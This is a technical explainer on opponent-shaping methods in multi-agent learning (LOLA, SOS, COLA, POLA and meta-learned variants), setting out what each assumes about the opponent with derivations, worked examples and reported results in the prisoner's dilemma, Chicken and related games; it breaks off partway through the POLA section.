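# Opponent shaping under limited information: what LOLA, POLA, LOQA and meta-learned methods assume, and what works without it

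## Games between learning agents, and what a player can know about its opponent

Opponent shaping is a family of methods in multi-agent learning in which one agent, the shaper, chooses its behaviour partly to influence how another agent learns. The other agent is called the opponent, even where both would gain from working together. The methods grew out of research on general-sum games, in which one player's gain need not be the other's loss. Agents that learn independently in such games often settle on outcomes that are bad for everyone. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first opponent-shaping method, LOLA, which differentiates through the opponent's next update. LOLA and most of its successors rely on facts about the opponent that a player often lacks.

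### The games

The standard test is the prisoner's dilemma, which the Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* describes in years of prison. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they serve one year each, and if both defect, they serve two. If only one defects, that player goes free and the other serves three years. Defecting saves a player one year whatever the other does, so two players who reason this way both defect and serve two years each instead of one. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same pair plays repeatedly, and each player can react to the other's earlier choices.

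Papers write the payoffs on different scales. Foerster and colleagues use the prison years as negative rewards, as does *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022), which introduced M-FOS. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that POLA and LOQA, two later relatives of LOLA, use the same numbers, but it uses the other common scale for its own method, DUOS. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024), whose method is COALA-PG, uses a third set of numbers.

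| Payoff to one player per round | Both cooperate | It alone cooperates | It alone defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, POLA, LOQA, M-FOS | −1 | −3 | 0 | −2 |
| COALA-PG | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| DUOS | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

The COALA-PG payoffs are LOLA's with 2 added to each, which leaves the incentives unchanged. The DUOS payoffs define a slightly different game, in which defecting against a cooperator gains 2 instead of 1. Averages of −1 on LOLA's scale and 3 on DUOS's both indicate steady cooperation, but intermediate scores do not convert exactly. Lee and colleagues also ran LOLA and M-FOS on the DUOS payoffs, so their scores for those methods are on a different scale from those in the original papers.

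The best-known strategy for the repeated game is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Two tit-for-tat players always cooperate and each earn −1 per round on LOLA's scale, while two players who always defect each earn −2. Both pairs are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The infinitely repeated game has infinitely many other equilibria, so equilibrium theory does not determine which outcome a pair of learners will reach.

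Matching pennies is a purely competitive game. Each player shows heads or tails. One player wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal odds, so an opponent can exploit any habit it learns.

*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) introduced the Coin Game, which adapts the prisoner's dilemma to a small grid where a red and a blue player collect red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Two players who take every coin they can therefore average zero. Cooperation means leaving the other player's coins alone, which takes many moves to carry out.

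### Policies, gradient steps and three time scales

A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, researchers usually let a policy depend only on the last round, so five probabilities of cooperating fully describe it, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Policy parameters are the numbers that encode the policy, such as those five probabilities in some transformed form or the thousands of weights of a neural network.

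Most of the learners discussed here improve by gradient steps. The gradient of an agent's return lists how much the return would change if each parameter rose slightly, and a gradient step moves all the parameters a small distance in the direction of fastest improvement. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the two players' parameters and V₁(θ₁, θ₂) for the first player's expected return. A naive learner in the first seat updates by

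θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)/∂θ₁

where δ is the step size. The derivative holds θ₂ fixed. A naive learner thus treats the other agent as an unchanging part of the environment, although the other agent is usually taking steps of its own.

For policies that depend only on the previous round, a formula gives V₁ exactly. In the Coin Game no such formula is available, so the agent estimates its return and gradient from rollouts, which are real or simulated runs of play. Foerster and colleagues used batches of 4,000 rollouts.

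Three units of time recur. A round is one joint move. An episode is a run of rounds during which both policies stay fixed, and the agents learn between episodes. A lifetime, also called a "meta-episode" or "trial", is the whole series of episodes with one opponent, during which neither agent's learning is reset. In Lee and colleagues' matrix-game tournaments, a lifetime has 50 episodes of 20 rounds each, and an episode is called a "match". In *Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023), a trial has 1,000 episodes of 100 rounds each.

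The distinction matters because the shaper and its opponent may learn at different speeds. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) uses language models for both players. The naive learner updates its parameters after every episode, while the shaper updates only at the end of the trial, after seeing the naive learner change several times.

### Why two naive learners usually defect

*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) gives a short derivation for a simplified dilemma. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by b, with b larger than c. Each policy consists of p, the chance of cooperating after the other player cooperated, and q, the chance after the other defected. The difference r = p − q measures how strongly a player reciprocates. It is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for a player who ignores what the other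 does.

Let x₁ and x₂ be the long-run shares of rounds in which the players cooperate. The first player earns b·x₂ − c·x₁. The second player's share depends on the first's, since x₂ = q₂ + r₂·x₁. Substituting gives

payoff to player 1 = b·q₂ + (b·r₂ − c)·x₁

The first player gains by cooperating more only if r₂ is greater than c/b. LOLA's payoffs are those of this game with b = 2 and c = 1, minus 2 points a round, so the threshold is one half. If p and q are initially drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, r exceeds one half only one time in eight. In most pairs, therefore, both players' gradients initially point towards defection.

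Recovery is hard once the slide toward defection has begun. In the same model, a gradient step changes p in proportion to how often the other player cooperates, and q in proportion to how often it defects. When defection is common, learners mainly reduce q, their willingness to forgive. Their response to cooperation, p, would have to be strong to make cooperation worthwhile again, but it changes little because the other player rarely cooperates.

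Experiments support this account. In the study by Foerster and colleagues, pairs of naive learners ended training with an average of −1.98 per round over 50 runs, almost exactly the score for constant defection. Lerer and Peysakhovich found that policy gradient learners cooperated reliably only when the payoffs made cooperation the better choice regardless of what the other player did, which removes the dilemma. They attribute the failure to basins of attraction: more starting points lead to simple mutual defection than to policies that sustain cooperation. Longer memory does not solve the problem either. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), agents had the full history of each episode, but those trained only against another learner still collapsed into defection.

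There are exceptions. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated populations of 2,500 gradient learners, each adjusting to all the others. The population ended in constant defection when all learners shared one learning rate, but reached a forgiving form of tit-for-tat when the rates varied widely. Slow learners still had a high p when everyone's q had collapsed, which made cooperation profitable again. Q-learners, which keep a running estimate of what each action is worth, can be another exception. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, self-play leads them to a policy called Pavlov, which keeps cooperating after mutual cooperation and returns to it after mutual defection. In the paper's experiments, dropping any one of three assumptions prevented that result.

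In this derivation, the naive learner's gradient accounts for how the opponent's current policy will react within an episode, through the term b·r₂, but not for how that policy will change between episodes. The first player can influence this change because the opponent's gradient step depends on r₁, which the first player controls. If the first player reciprocates strongly enough, a naive opponent's gradient turns towards cooperation.

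### The general shaping formula

Shaping methods add this missing effect. The general form below comes from Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, whose own method shapes what the opponent believes. Let η stand for whatever internal state drives the opponent's behaviour. It could be a set of network weights or a belief about the shaper. The opponent updates it by some rule U:

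η(next) = U(η, θ₁, what the opponent observes)

The shaper's return J₁ depends on its own parameters θ₁ and on η. By the chain rule, its full gradient is

∇J₁ = ∂J₁/∂θ₁ + (∂η/∂θ₁)ᵀ · ∂J₁/∂η

The direct term, on the left of the plus sign, measures how the shaper's parameters θ₁ affect its return when the opponent's state is held fixed. The shaping term measures how θ₁ affects the shaper's return indirectly, by changing the state the opponent reaches through learning.

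An example with b = 2 and c = 1 shows how the terms can disagree. Suppose the opponent ignores the past and cooperates with probability y, currently 0.5, and the shaper has p = q = 0.5. The opponent earns 2·x₁ − y, and x₁ rises with y at the rate p − q, which is zero here. The opponent's gradient is therefore 2(p − q) − 1 = −1, and a step of size 0.2 lowers y from 0.5 to 0.3.

Raising p makes the shaper kinder to a cooperating opponent, which directly lowers the shaper's payoff, so the direct term is −0.3. But it also makes cooperation more rewarding for the opponent. Each unit of p increases the updated y by 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, and each unit of y is worth 2 to the shaper, so the shaping term is +0.8 and the total is +0.5. A naive learner in the shaper's position would use only the current y, calculate −0.5, and lower p.

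To compute the shaping term, the shaper has to know or estimate three things. The first is the opponent's present state, here y = 0.5, because the update starts from there. The second is the opponent's update rule, which in the example includes its payoffs and step size. With a step size below 0.1 the total turns negative, so a shaper whose estimate fell on the wrong side of 0.1 would move p in the wrong direction. If the opponent gained nothing from the shaper's cooperation, the shaping term would be zero. The third is how the opponent's state affects the shaper's return, which depends on the behaviour that state produces as well as on the shaper's own payoffs.

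Weis and colleagues divide existing methods into two groups by how they obtain the shaping effect. Methods in the first group model the opponent's update explicitly and differentiate through it, much as in the example. Methods in the second group extend the learning problem over many episodes, try out ways of behaving, and keep those that bring a high total return while the opponent learns. These methods don't need a formula for U, but they need a great deal of experience with an opponent that learns by U.

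### Kinds of knowledge

Papers describe their requirements in varying terms, but seven kinds of access cover the main cases.

- Weights: the opponent's actual parameters. With them a shaper can differentiate through an update exactly as the opponent performs it. Observation cannot recover them, because different weights can encode the same policy. Foerster and colleagues give the example of reordering the units inside a network, which leaves behaviour unchanged.
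- Policy: the opponent's probability of each action in each situation, however it is encoded. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma this is a table of five numbers, far less than a network's weights but still more than any single game reveals.
- Rewards or values: what each outcome pays the opponent, or what the opponent expects to earn from each action. These determine which way it will learn. A shaper that assumes the game is symmetric has assumed this knowledge.
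- Learning rule and step size: how the opponent turns experience into a new policy, and how far it moves each time.
- Observed actions only: the record of play. A shaper can fit an opponent model to it, but the estimate is rough. In a 20-round episode, 19 rounds after the opening are spread over four situations, and a situation that never occurs supplies no data at all.
- A simulator: a program that runs the game and the opponent forward from a chosen point without affecting the score. In the tournaments of Lee and colleagues, a method named Reciprocator, which rewards an agent for answering the other's influence in kind, plays 2,048 unscored practice episodes in the matrix games before every update.
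- Practice play with resets: entire lifetimes against opponents that begin learning afresh each time. The shaper can treat such an opponent as a black box, running it without looking inside. The Cooperative AI Foundation presents this as the advantage of M-FOS over methods that need a differentiable model.

These kinds overlap. A player that knows the opponent's policy, payoffs and learning rule can build a simulator, and a player with a simulator that restarts can generate as many practice lifetimes as it wants. Inference in the other direction is much weaker. A record of the opponent's actions gives an approximate policy but does not directly reveal the opponent's payoffs or step size.

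### Training and deployment

A shaper may use information about its opponent in training, before the scored play begins, or in deployment, when it meets an opponent it did not choose. Basic LOLA does not separate the two phases. It learns during the encounter, so it needs the opponent's parameters, payoffs and learning rule at every update. Methods with a long training phase can use much of this information before deployment instead, and claims that they need no access to it often apply only to deployment.

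Lu and colleagues write that M-FOS, an early meta-learned method, works without access to the opponent's learning algorithm or reward. However, its training procedure initialises both agents anew at the start of each practice lifetime, then lets the opponent update by its own rule after every episode. Training therefore requires a working copy of that rule, though not a description of it. In the matrix games, M-FOS also takes the opponent's latest policy as input, both in training and in deployment. The settings that Lee and colleagues used to reproduce M-FOS in these games amount to about 4.2 million practice lifetimes of 100 episodes each.

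Meulemans and colleagues likewise list as a merit of COALA-PG that it needs no privileged information, such as the opponents' policies or learning rules. This is true of the agent's inputs, since it acts on its own history of play, but the training environment contains simulated co-players and initialises and updates their parameters.

Lee and colleagues state that DUOS needs opponent information only during meta-training, the practice over many lifetimes that prepares an agent to adapt within a new one. When deployed in the matrix games, it uses its own payoffs, its own policy and the moves and rewards it has observed. They report that the versions of LOLA and POLA they tested fit a model to the opponent's actions, so these methods do not need to see the opponent's policy, but they still take the opponent's payoffs as given and assume that the opponent learns naively.

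Methods that move knowledge of the opponent into training still assume that the eventual opponent will resemble the training opponents. The tournaments show this in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each may swerve or go straight. With the payoffs Lee and colleagues use, both drivers earn 3 if both swerve and nothing if neither does, while a driver who goes straight against one who swerves earns 4. M-FOS and a related method, Shaper, had trained only against naive learners, which give way. Each earned about 3.9 per round against a naive learner, but when they played each other they mostly crashed, earning 0.06 and 0.26.

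## LOLA: differentiating through the opponent's next update

LOLA ("learning with opponent-learning awareness") adds a shaping term to the naive learner's gradient step. It computes this term assuming that the opponent's next update will be a naive gradient step.

### From the look-ahead objective to the update

A naive learner in the first seat tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its return against the opponent's present policy. Foerster and colleagues replace this with the return after the opponent's next step:

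V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = α · ∂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)/∂θ₂

Δθ₂ is the step a naive opponent would take, and α is the step size the shaper assumes for that opponent (called the look-ahead rate in later papers). Δθ₂ depends on θ₁ because the opponent's gradient depends on how the shaper plays.

For a small step, a first-order Taylor expansion replaces V₁ with its straight-line approximation around the current θ₂:

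V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂

LOLA follows the gradient of the right-hand side with respect to θ₁. Both factors in the last product vary with θ₁, so differentiating it produces two terms in addition to the naive gradient:

- Anticipation term: α · (∂²V₁/∂θ₁∂θ₂) · ∂V₂/∂θ₂. This adjusts the shaper's own direction to where the opponent is about to be.
- Shaping term: α · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂) · ∂V₁/∂θ₂. This favours changes in θ₁ that turn the opponent's step in a direction that benefits the shaper.

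Foerster and colleagues dropped the anticipation term in order to concentrate on shaping. The LOLA update is therefore

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δα · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂) · ∂V₁/∂θ₂

Sane and colleagues point out that this is the general shaping formula when the opponent's internal state is its parameters and its update rule is one gradient step.

In the previous section's prisoner's dilemma example, the anticipation term is 0.2, the difference between the naive gradient (−0.5) and the direct term (−0.3). Dropping it lowers the total from +0.5 to +0.3, so LOLA still moves in the same direction.

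Each factor in the update requires different knowledge.

| Factor | What it measures | What the shaper must know |
|---|---|---|
| ∂V₁/∂θ₁ | Effect of the shaper's parameters on its own return | Its own payoffs, and the opponent's current policy or a sample of play against it |
| ∂V₁/∂θ₂ | Effect of the opponent's parameters on the shaper's return | Its own payoffs and the opponent's parameters |
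| ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ | Effect of the shaper's parameters on the opponent's gradient | The opponent's return function and parameters |
| α | Length of the opponent's step | The opponent's step size |

A naive learner needs only the first row, which it can estimate from its own rewards.

### What a wrong payoff or step size costs

A game with one number per player is enough to show how errors in these inputs affect the result. Let

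V₁ = θ₂ − θ₁²/2 and V₂ = θ₁θ₂ − θ₂²/2

The shaper's reward increases with θ₂ and decreases as θ₁ moves away from zero. The opponent's gradient is θ₁ − θ₂, so the opponent gradually moves θ₂ toward θ₁.

A naive agent in the shaper's position has the gradient −θ₁, so it converges to θ₁ = 0. The opponent also converges to 0, and the agent earns 0. For LOLA, ∂V₁/∂θ₂ and ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ both equal 1, so the gradient is −θ₁ + α and the shaper converges to θ₁ = α. With α = 0.5, the opponent also converges to 0.5, and the shaper earns 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375.

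Now suppose the opponent's payoff contains −θ₁θ₂ instead of θ₁θ₂, so the opponent moves to −θ₁. A shaper that still uses the original payoff goes to 0.5 as before, but the opponent goes to −0.5, and the shaper earns −0.625, which is less than it would have earned without shaping. With the correct payoff, LOLA would have settled at −0.5 and earned 0.375.

| Shaper | Opponent | θ₁ at rest | θ₂ at rest | Shaper's return |
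|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | As assumed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LOLA, α = 0.5 | As assumed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| LOLA, α = 1 | As assumed | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| LOLA, α = 3 | As assumed | 3 | 3 | −1.5 |
| LOLA, α = 0.5 | Payoff contains −θ₁θ₂ | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.625 |
| LOLA, α = 0.5 | Never learns, stays at 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.125 |

LOLA can earn more by overestimating the opponent's step size than by estimating it correctly. With an assumed step size of α, it earns α − α²/2 against the kind of opponent it models. This payoff peaks at α = 1 and is negative above 2. The opponent's real step size affects how fast the opponent settles but not where, so it does not appear in the formula. If the real step size is 0.1, a shaper that sets α correctly earns only 0.095, while one that overestimates it tenfold earns 0.5. Overestimating helps here because LOLA counts the opponent's response over only one step,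 while the opponent keeps responding for many more. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* lists this short horizon among LOLA's main limitations. A larger α can compensate for it, but choosing a good value requires knowledge of the game, and α = 3 earns −1.5.

Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, tested this by fixing the real step size at 1 and varying the assumed one from 0.1 to 100. The agents played single-round versions of the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. In both games, each agent can predict how the other will play against it, so its policy can respond to the predicted action, much as a policy in a repeated game responds to the previous action.

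In the prisoner's dilemma, pairs of LOLA learners always defected, as naive learners do, when each assumed that the other's step size was very small. They cooperated almost every time when the assumed step size was about three times the real one. At larger values, cooperation became less reliable but remained the most common outcome.

Errors do more harm in Chicken. In Hutter's version, both players earn 30 if they both swerve and −30 if they crash. If only one swerves, that player earns 0 and the other earns 40. When one LOLA learner assumed a step size of 3 and its opponent assumed the correct value of 1, the first averaged 33.0 and the opponent 9.8. When the first learner assumed 10 instead, it earned 0 and the opponent earned 40.

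Hutter obtained these scores by differentiating the look-ahead objective exactly. With the Taylor approximation and large assumed steps, both players tended to go straight, because each one's update assumed that this would force the other to swerve. In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) also found that at high look-ahead rates the Taylor version of LOLA crashed in Chicken, while the exact version swerved. The Taylor expansion is valid only for small steps, so raising α to compensate for the short horizon also makes the approximation worse.

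### Estimating the update from play

The derivation treats V₁ and V₂ as functions that the shaper can differentiate. In games without a formula for the return, Foerster and colleagues estimate each derivative from sampled episodes. Their estimator for the mixed second derivative is

∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · r₂(t) · g₁(t) · g₂(t)ᵀ ]

Here r₂(t) is the opponent's reward in round t, and γ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. The vector g₁(t) is the gradient of log π₁ with respect to θ₁, summed over all rounds up to t, where π₁ is the probability the shaper gave to the action it took. g₂(t) is the same sum for the opponent, with respect to θ₂. The formula works because the two agents choose their actions independently, so the probability of an episode is a product in which one part depends on θ₁ and another on θ₂, and each derivative acts on its own part.

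With sampling, the shaper does not need a formula for V₂, but it still needs the opponent's rewards r₂(t), which it must observe or calculate from known payoffs. It also needs g₂(t), which describes how each of the opponent's weights affected the probability of the actions the opponent took. A record of those actions is not enough to compute g₂(t), so the shaper has to run the opponent's network and differentiate it.

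The estimate is also noisy because it multiplies each reward by two sums that both grow with the length of the episode, so Foerster and colleagues needed batches of 4,000 episodes, all played with both policies fixed. They compare this setup to a fleet of self-driving cars that collects data and periodically receives a new policy. An opponent that updates after every episode never plays 4,000 episodes with the same policy.

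*DiCE* (2018) reduced this burden by introducing a way to write a sampled objective so that standard software can differentiate it repeatedly and correctly. With this method, LOLA agents learned to cooperate in the iterated prisoner's dilemma from batches of 64 episodes. Agents using the original estimator did not learn stably at that batch size. The method also lets the shaper look ahead several of the opponent's updates.

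However, the procedure still uses the opponent's parameters, rewards and step size to compute the predicted steps. It then plays further episodes against the predicted opponent. Because the real opponent has not yet adopted the predicted policy, these episodes can only take place in a simulator. The original estimator needed larger batches but did not require a simulator, because it used only the agents' current policies.

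### The original experiments

Foerster and colleagues first tested LOLA in the iterated prisoner's dilemma with exact derivatives. Over 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents averaged a reward of −1.06 per round, close to the −1 of steady cooperation. They reported a tit-for-tat frequency of 81.0% for LOLA and 20.8% for naive learners. Naive pairs averaged −1.98, so only about 2% of them could have cooperated throughout, despite the 20.8% tit-for-tat figure. With sampled derivatives, LOLA's tit-for-tat frequency fell to 66.4% and its average reward to −1.17.

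In matching pennies, LOLA agents reached the equilibrium of random play in 98.8% of cases with exact derivatives and 93.2% with sampled ones. Naive learners, whose strategies drifted towards predictable play, reached it in 0% and 13.2% of cases, respectively.

"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" also pairs different kinds of learner. Second-order LOLA assumes its opponent is an ordinary LOLA agent instead of a naive learner. The first number in each cell is the average reward of the learner named in the row.

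| | Against naive | Against LOLA | Against second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 | −1.46, −1.46 |
| LOLA | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 | −1.14, −1.17 |

Switching from naive learning to LOLA raises a player's reward against all three opponents. The naive learner also gains from playing against a LOLA agent, though less than the LOLA agent does. Going one order further does not help, since a second-order agent earns −1.17 against LOLA, compared with −1.04 for an ordinary LOLA agent.

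The same table shows how much an agent loses by assuming the wrong learning rule for its opponent. Against a naive learner, ordinary LOLA predicts the right kind of update and earns −1.28, while second-order LOLA wrongly predicts a shaping opponent and earns −1.46. The second-order agent still does far better than a naive learner in the same position.

A round-robin tournament in the same paper supports the same conclusion. LOLA played against two kinds of Q-learner and against two methods, policy hill-climbing and WoLF ("win or learn fast"), that shift probability towards the actions with the highest estimated value. None of these follows the update that LOLA predicts, but LOLA still had the highest average return in the prisoner's dilemma and finished near the middle in matching pennies. In the prisoner's dilemma, a policy that rewards cooperation gives many kinds of learner an incentive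 to cooperate, so LOLA can succeed even when it gets the details of the opponent's next update wrong.

The Coin Game tested LOLA with neural networks. Naive learners took coins of either colour indiscriminately. When LOLA agents had access to each other's weights, about 80% of the coins they took were their own colour. When they fitted a model of the opponent instead, the share was about 60% and training was less stable. Indiscriminate play gives 50%, so using a fitted model preserved only about a third of the improvement.

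These Coin Game figures are now mainly of historical interest. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reports errors in the original code, including one that always resolved ties in favour of the red player, and concludes that the results cannot be reproduced. In the corrected version, LOLA agents using the *DiCE* estimator soon learned to take every coin, even with access to their opponent's weights. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because the later one also used shorter episodes and a different network.

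### Replacing the weights with an opponent model

LOLA with opponent modelling is the authors' answer to the problem that an adversary will usually hide its parameters. The shaper sets up its own network to represent the opponent and chooses the weights that make the observed actions most probable:

θ̂₂ = the θ that maximises Σₜ log π_θ(opponent's action in round t | situation in round t)

It keeps refitting this model to the most recent play, because the opponent keeps changing, and uses θ̂₂ wherever the update calls for θ₂.

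Given enough data, this procedure can recover the opponent's behaviour but not its weights, because reordering a network's hidden units changes the weights without changing the behaviour. The recurrent layer in the original Coin Game agents has 32 hidden units, so about 10³⁵ orderings fit the record equally well.

Reordering would be harmless on its own, because it rearranges the entries of ∂V₁/∂θ₂ and of the mixed derivative in the same way, so their product stays the same. Rescaling does change the product. If the shaper in the scalar game represents the opponent's number θ₂ as 2φ and treats φ as the parameter, the opponent's possible behaviour and payoffs are unchanged, but both derivatives double and the shaping term quadruples. With α = 0.5, the shaper now rests at θ₁ = 2 and earns 0 instead of 0.375. Zhao and colleagues showed that LOLA's outcome in the prisoner's dilemma also depends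 on how the shaper encodes its opponent model, even when the model matches the opponent's behaviour perfectly.

With limited data, the match is also imperfect. Foerster and colleagues attribute the weaker Coin Game result to errors in the fitted parameters, which make the gradient estimates noisier and biased.

An opponent model also replaces only one of LOLA's inputs. It does not provide the opponent's rewards, step size or learning rule, and the estimator for the mixed derivative still contains r₂(t). In the 2026 tournaments of Lee and colleagues, LOLA with an opponent model had the second-highest score in the prisoner's dilemma but ranked above only the naive learner in matching pennies.

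### When both agents shape: SOS and COLA

When two LOLA agents meet, each predicts a naive step that the other will not take. In the prisoner's dilemma this does little harm, but Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, constructed a game in which both agents lose by it. Two riders sit on a tandem bicycle facing opposite ways and pedal with forces x and y. Their payoffs are

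V₁ = 2x − (x + y)² and V₂ = 2y − (x + y)²

Each rider prefers to pedal forwards, but the bicycle moves smoothly only if one pedals backwards while the other pedals forwards. Two naive learners settle where x + y = 1, and their payoffs add up to zero. A LOLA agent reasons that if it pedals harder, the other will ease off. When both act on this expectation, neither eases off. With the anticipation term included and α below one quarter, they can come to rest only where

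x + y = (1 − 2α)/(1 − 4α)

which is always more than 1. At α = 0.1 the sum is 4/3, and the two agents lose an average of 4/9 each. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant".

Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) restores the anticipation term and multiplies the shaping term by a factor p between 0 and 1. With p = 0 the agent only anticipates, a method known as LookAhead, and with p = 1 it uses full LOLA. SOS recalculates p at every step so that the combined update does not point against the LookAhead update, and so that p shrinks towards zero when the players' gradients become small, as they do near a resting point of naive learning.

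Letcher and colleagues proved that SOS converges to stable resting points of this kind if it starts near them and its step size is small enough. In their experiments, SOS learned tit-for-tat about as well as LOLA. In the tandem game, it brought the average loss back to zero.

The conditions that make SOS stable can also prevent useful shaping. Hutter compared the methods in an ultimatum game, where a proposer offers to split 10 dollars either equally or 8 to 2, and a responder can reject the unequal offer, leaving both with nothing. A naive responder always becomes more willing to accept the unequal offer, because 2 dollars is better than none. A LOLA responder with a large enough look-ahead rate can learn to refuse it, since refusal gives the proposer a reason to offer an equal split. An SOS responder can't learn to refuse, because it has only one parameter and the first condition forces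 that parameter to move in the same direction as LookAhead, towards acceptance.

LOLA agents can also exploit SOS agents. In Hutter's simulations of the tandem game, two SOS learners did better than two LOLA learners, but a LOLA learner facing an SOS learner did better still, at the SOS learner's expense. People choosing which of the two algorithms to deploy therefore face a prisoner's dilemma.

Willi and colleagues tried to correct the mistaken prediction itself. One approach is to keep raising the order, so that each agent models an opponent one order below its own. Two agents at the limit predict each other correctly if the updates converge, but the updates often don't. In the tandem game with α = 1, the predicted step roughly doubles with each order.

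Their alternative, Consistent LOLA or COLA, looks directly for a pair of update functions that agree with each other:

f₁ = α · ∂V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂)/∂θ₁ and f₂ = α · ∂V₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂)/∂θ₂

Each function gives one player's best gradient step, assuming the other player follows the other function. COLA represents f₁ and f₂ as neural networks, samples many pairs of policy parameters, and trains the networks to reduce the mismatch between the two sides of each equation. The agents then use the trained networks to update their policies.

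COLA converged over a wider range of look-ahead rates than LOLA. In the ultimatum game, it was the only method tested that consistently reached the equal split at a high rate. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, it came close to the best total payoff at a high rate, though its version of tit-for-tat was noisier than LOLA's. At a low rate it defected, as did every other method tested.

Earlier work had suggested that the mistaken prediction caused the arrogant behaviour. Willi and colleagues proved that correcting the prediction is not enough to prevent this behaviour. In the tandem game, even agents that correctly predict each other's updates can both move away from the resting points of naive learning.

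Neither method reduces what a shaper must know. SOS uses every player's gradients and second derivatives, both for the update and for p, so it needs the same parameters and payoffs as LOLA. COLA assumes access to the opponent's payoff function, parameters and gradients. Because it trains on parameter pairs from across the game, it must also evaluate the payoff functions at policies far from the current ones. Its predictions are correct only if the opponent follows the matching update function at the same look-ahead rate. A naive learner does not, so COLA, unlike LOLA, predicts the wrong step for the opponent LOLA was designed for.

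## POLA: updates that depend on behaviour instead of weights

LOLA's update uses derivatives with respect to the opponent's weights, so it depends on how a network encodes a policy as well as on the policy itself. Zhao and colleagues showed this with two networks of the same design that had different weights but behaved identically in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. After one LOLA update, their policies were far apart. POLA (proximal LOLA) aims to remove this dependence by measuring changes in behaviour instead of changes in weights.

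The flaw matters most when the shaper must infer the opponent's weights from observed play. Zhao and colleagues call LOLA "ill-specified" in this setting.

### How the encoding changes the update

The previous section's scalar game, with V₁ = θ₂ − θ₁²/2 and V₂ = θ₁θ₂ − θ₂²/2, shows the size of the effect. Writing the opponent's number as 2φ quadrupled LOLA's shaping term there. In general, writing it as θ₂ = cφ turns the term into αc², and the shaper comes to rest at θ₁ = αc². The opponent follows it to the same value, whatever c is. With α = 0.5, the results are:

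| c | θ₁ at rest | Shaper's return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.117 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.5 | −5.625 |

The opponent is the same in each of these rows. Changing c has the same effect as multiplying the assumed step size by c², so in this game the shaper could compensate by choosing a different α. With several parameters, changing the encoding can also change the direction of the predicted step, which no choice of α can correct.

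Zhao and colleagues built such a case in the prisoner's dilemma. Normally, each of a policy's five numbers controls cooperation in one situation. In the altered encoding, the number for "I cooperated and the other player defected" also reduces cooperation in the other four, with twice the weight. The same policies can still be expressed, but with different numbers.

With the usual encoding and tuned step sizes, LOLA learned tit-for-tat in every run, but with the altered encoding it never did. In those runs, its agents learned to cooperate about 96% of the time after the other player had exploited them and almost never in any other situation, including the opening round, so they defected throughout. A likely reason is that raising the number that controls cooperation after exploitation is the fastest way to reduce cooperation in the other four situations at once.

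### The inner and outer problems

POLA starts from another way of describing a gradient step. The step θ + δ∇V is the point x that maximises

V(θ) + ∇Vᵀ(x − θ) − |x − θ|²/(2δ)

The first two terms are a linear approximation of the return at x. The last term penalises moving away from θ, and methods that include such a penalty are called "proximal". Here the penalty depends on the distance between two sets of weights, so the encoding affects the result.

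POLA uses the actual return instead of the forecast, and penalises the difference between the old and new policies instead of the distance between their weights. Let x be parameters the shaper is considering, y parameters the opponent might move to, and D a measure of the difference between two policies. In its ideal form, POLA solves two problems, one inside the other.

- Inner problem (the opponent's predicted response to x): θ₂′(x) is the y that maximises V₂(x, y) − β_in · D(policy of θ₂, policy of y).
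- Outer problem (the shaper's own update): θ₁′ is the x that maximises V₁(x, θ₂′(x)) − β_out · D(policy of θ₁, policy of x).

The two β values set the strength of the penalties, and a larger value means a smaller move. Zhao and colleagues write the same problems in terms of losses to minimise.

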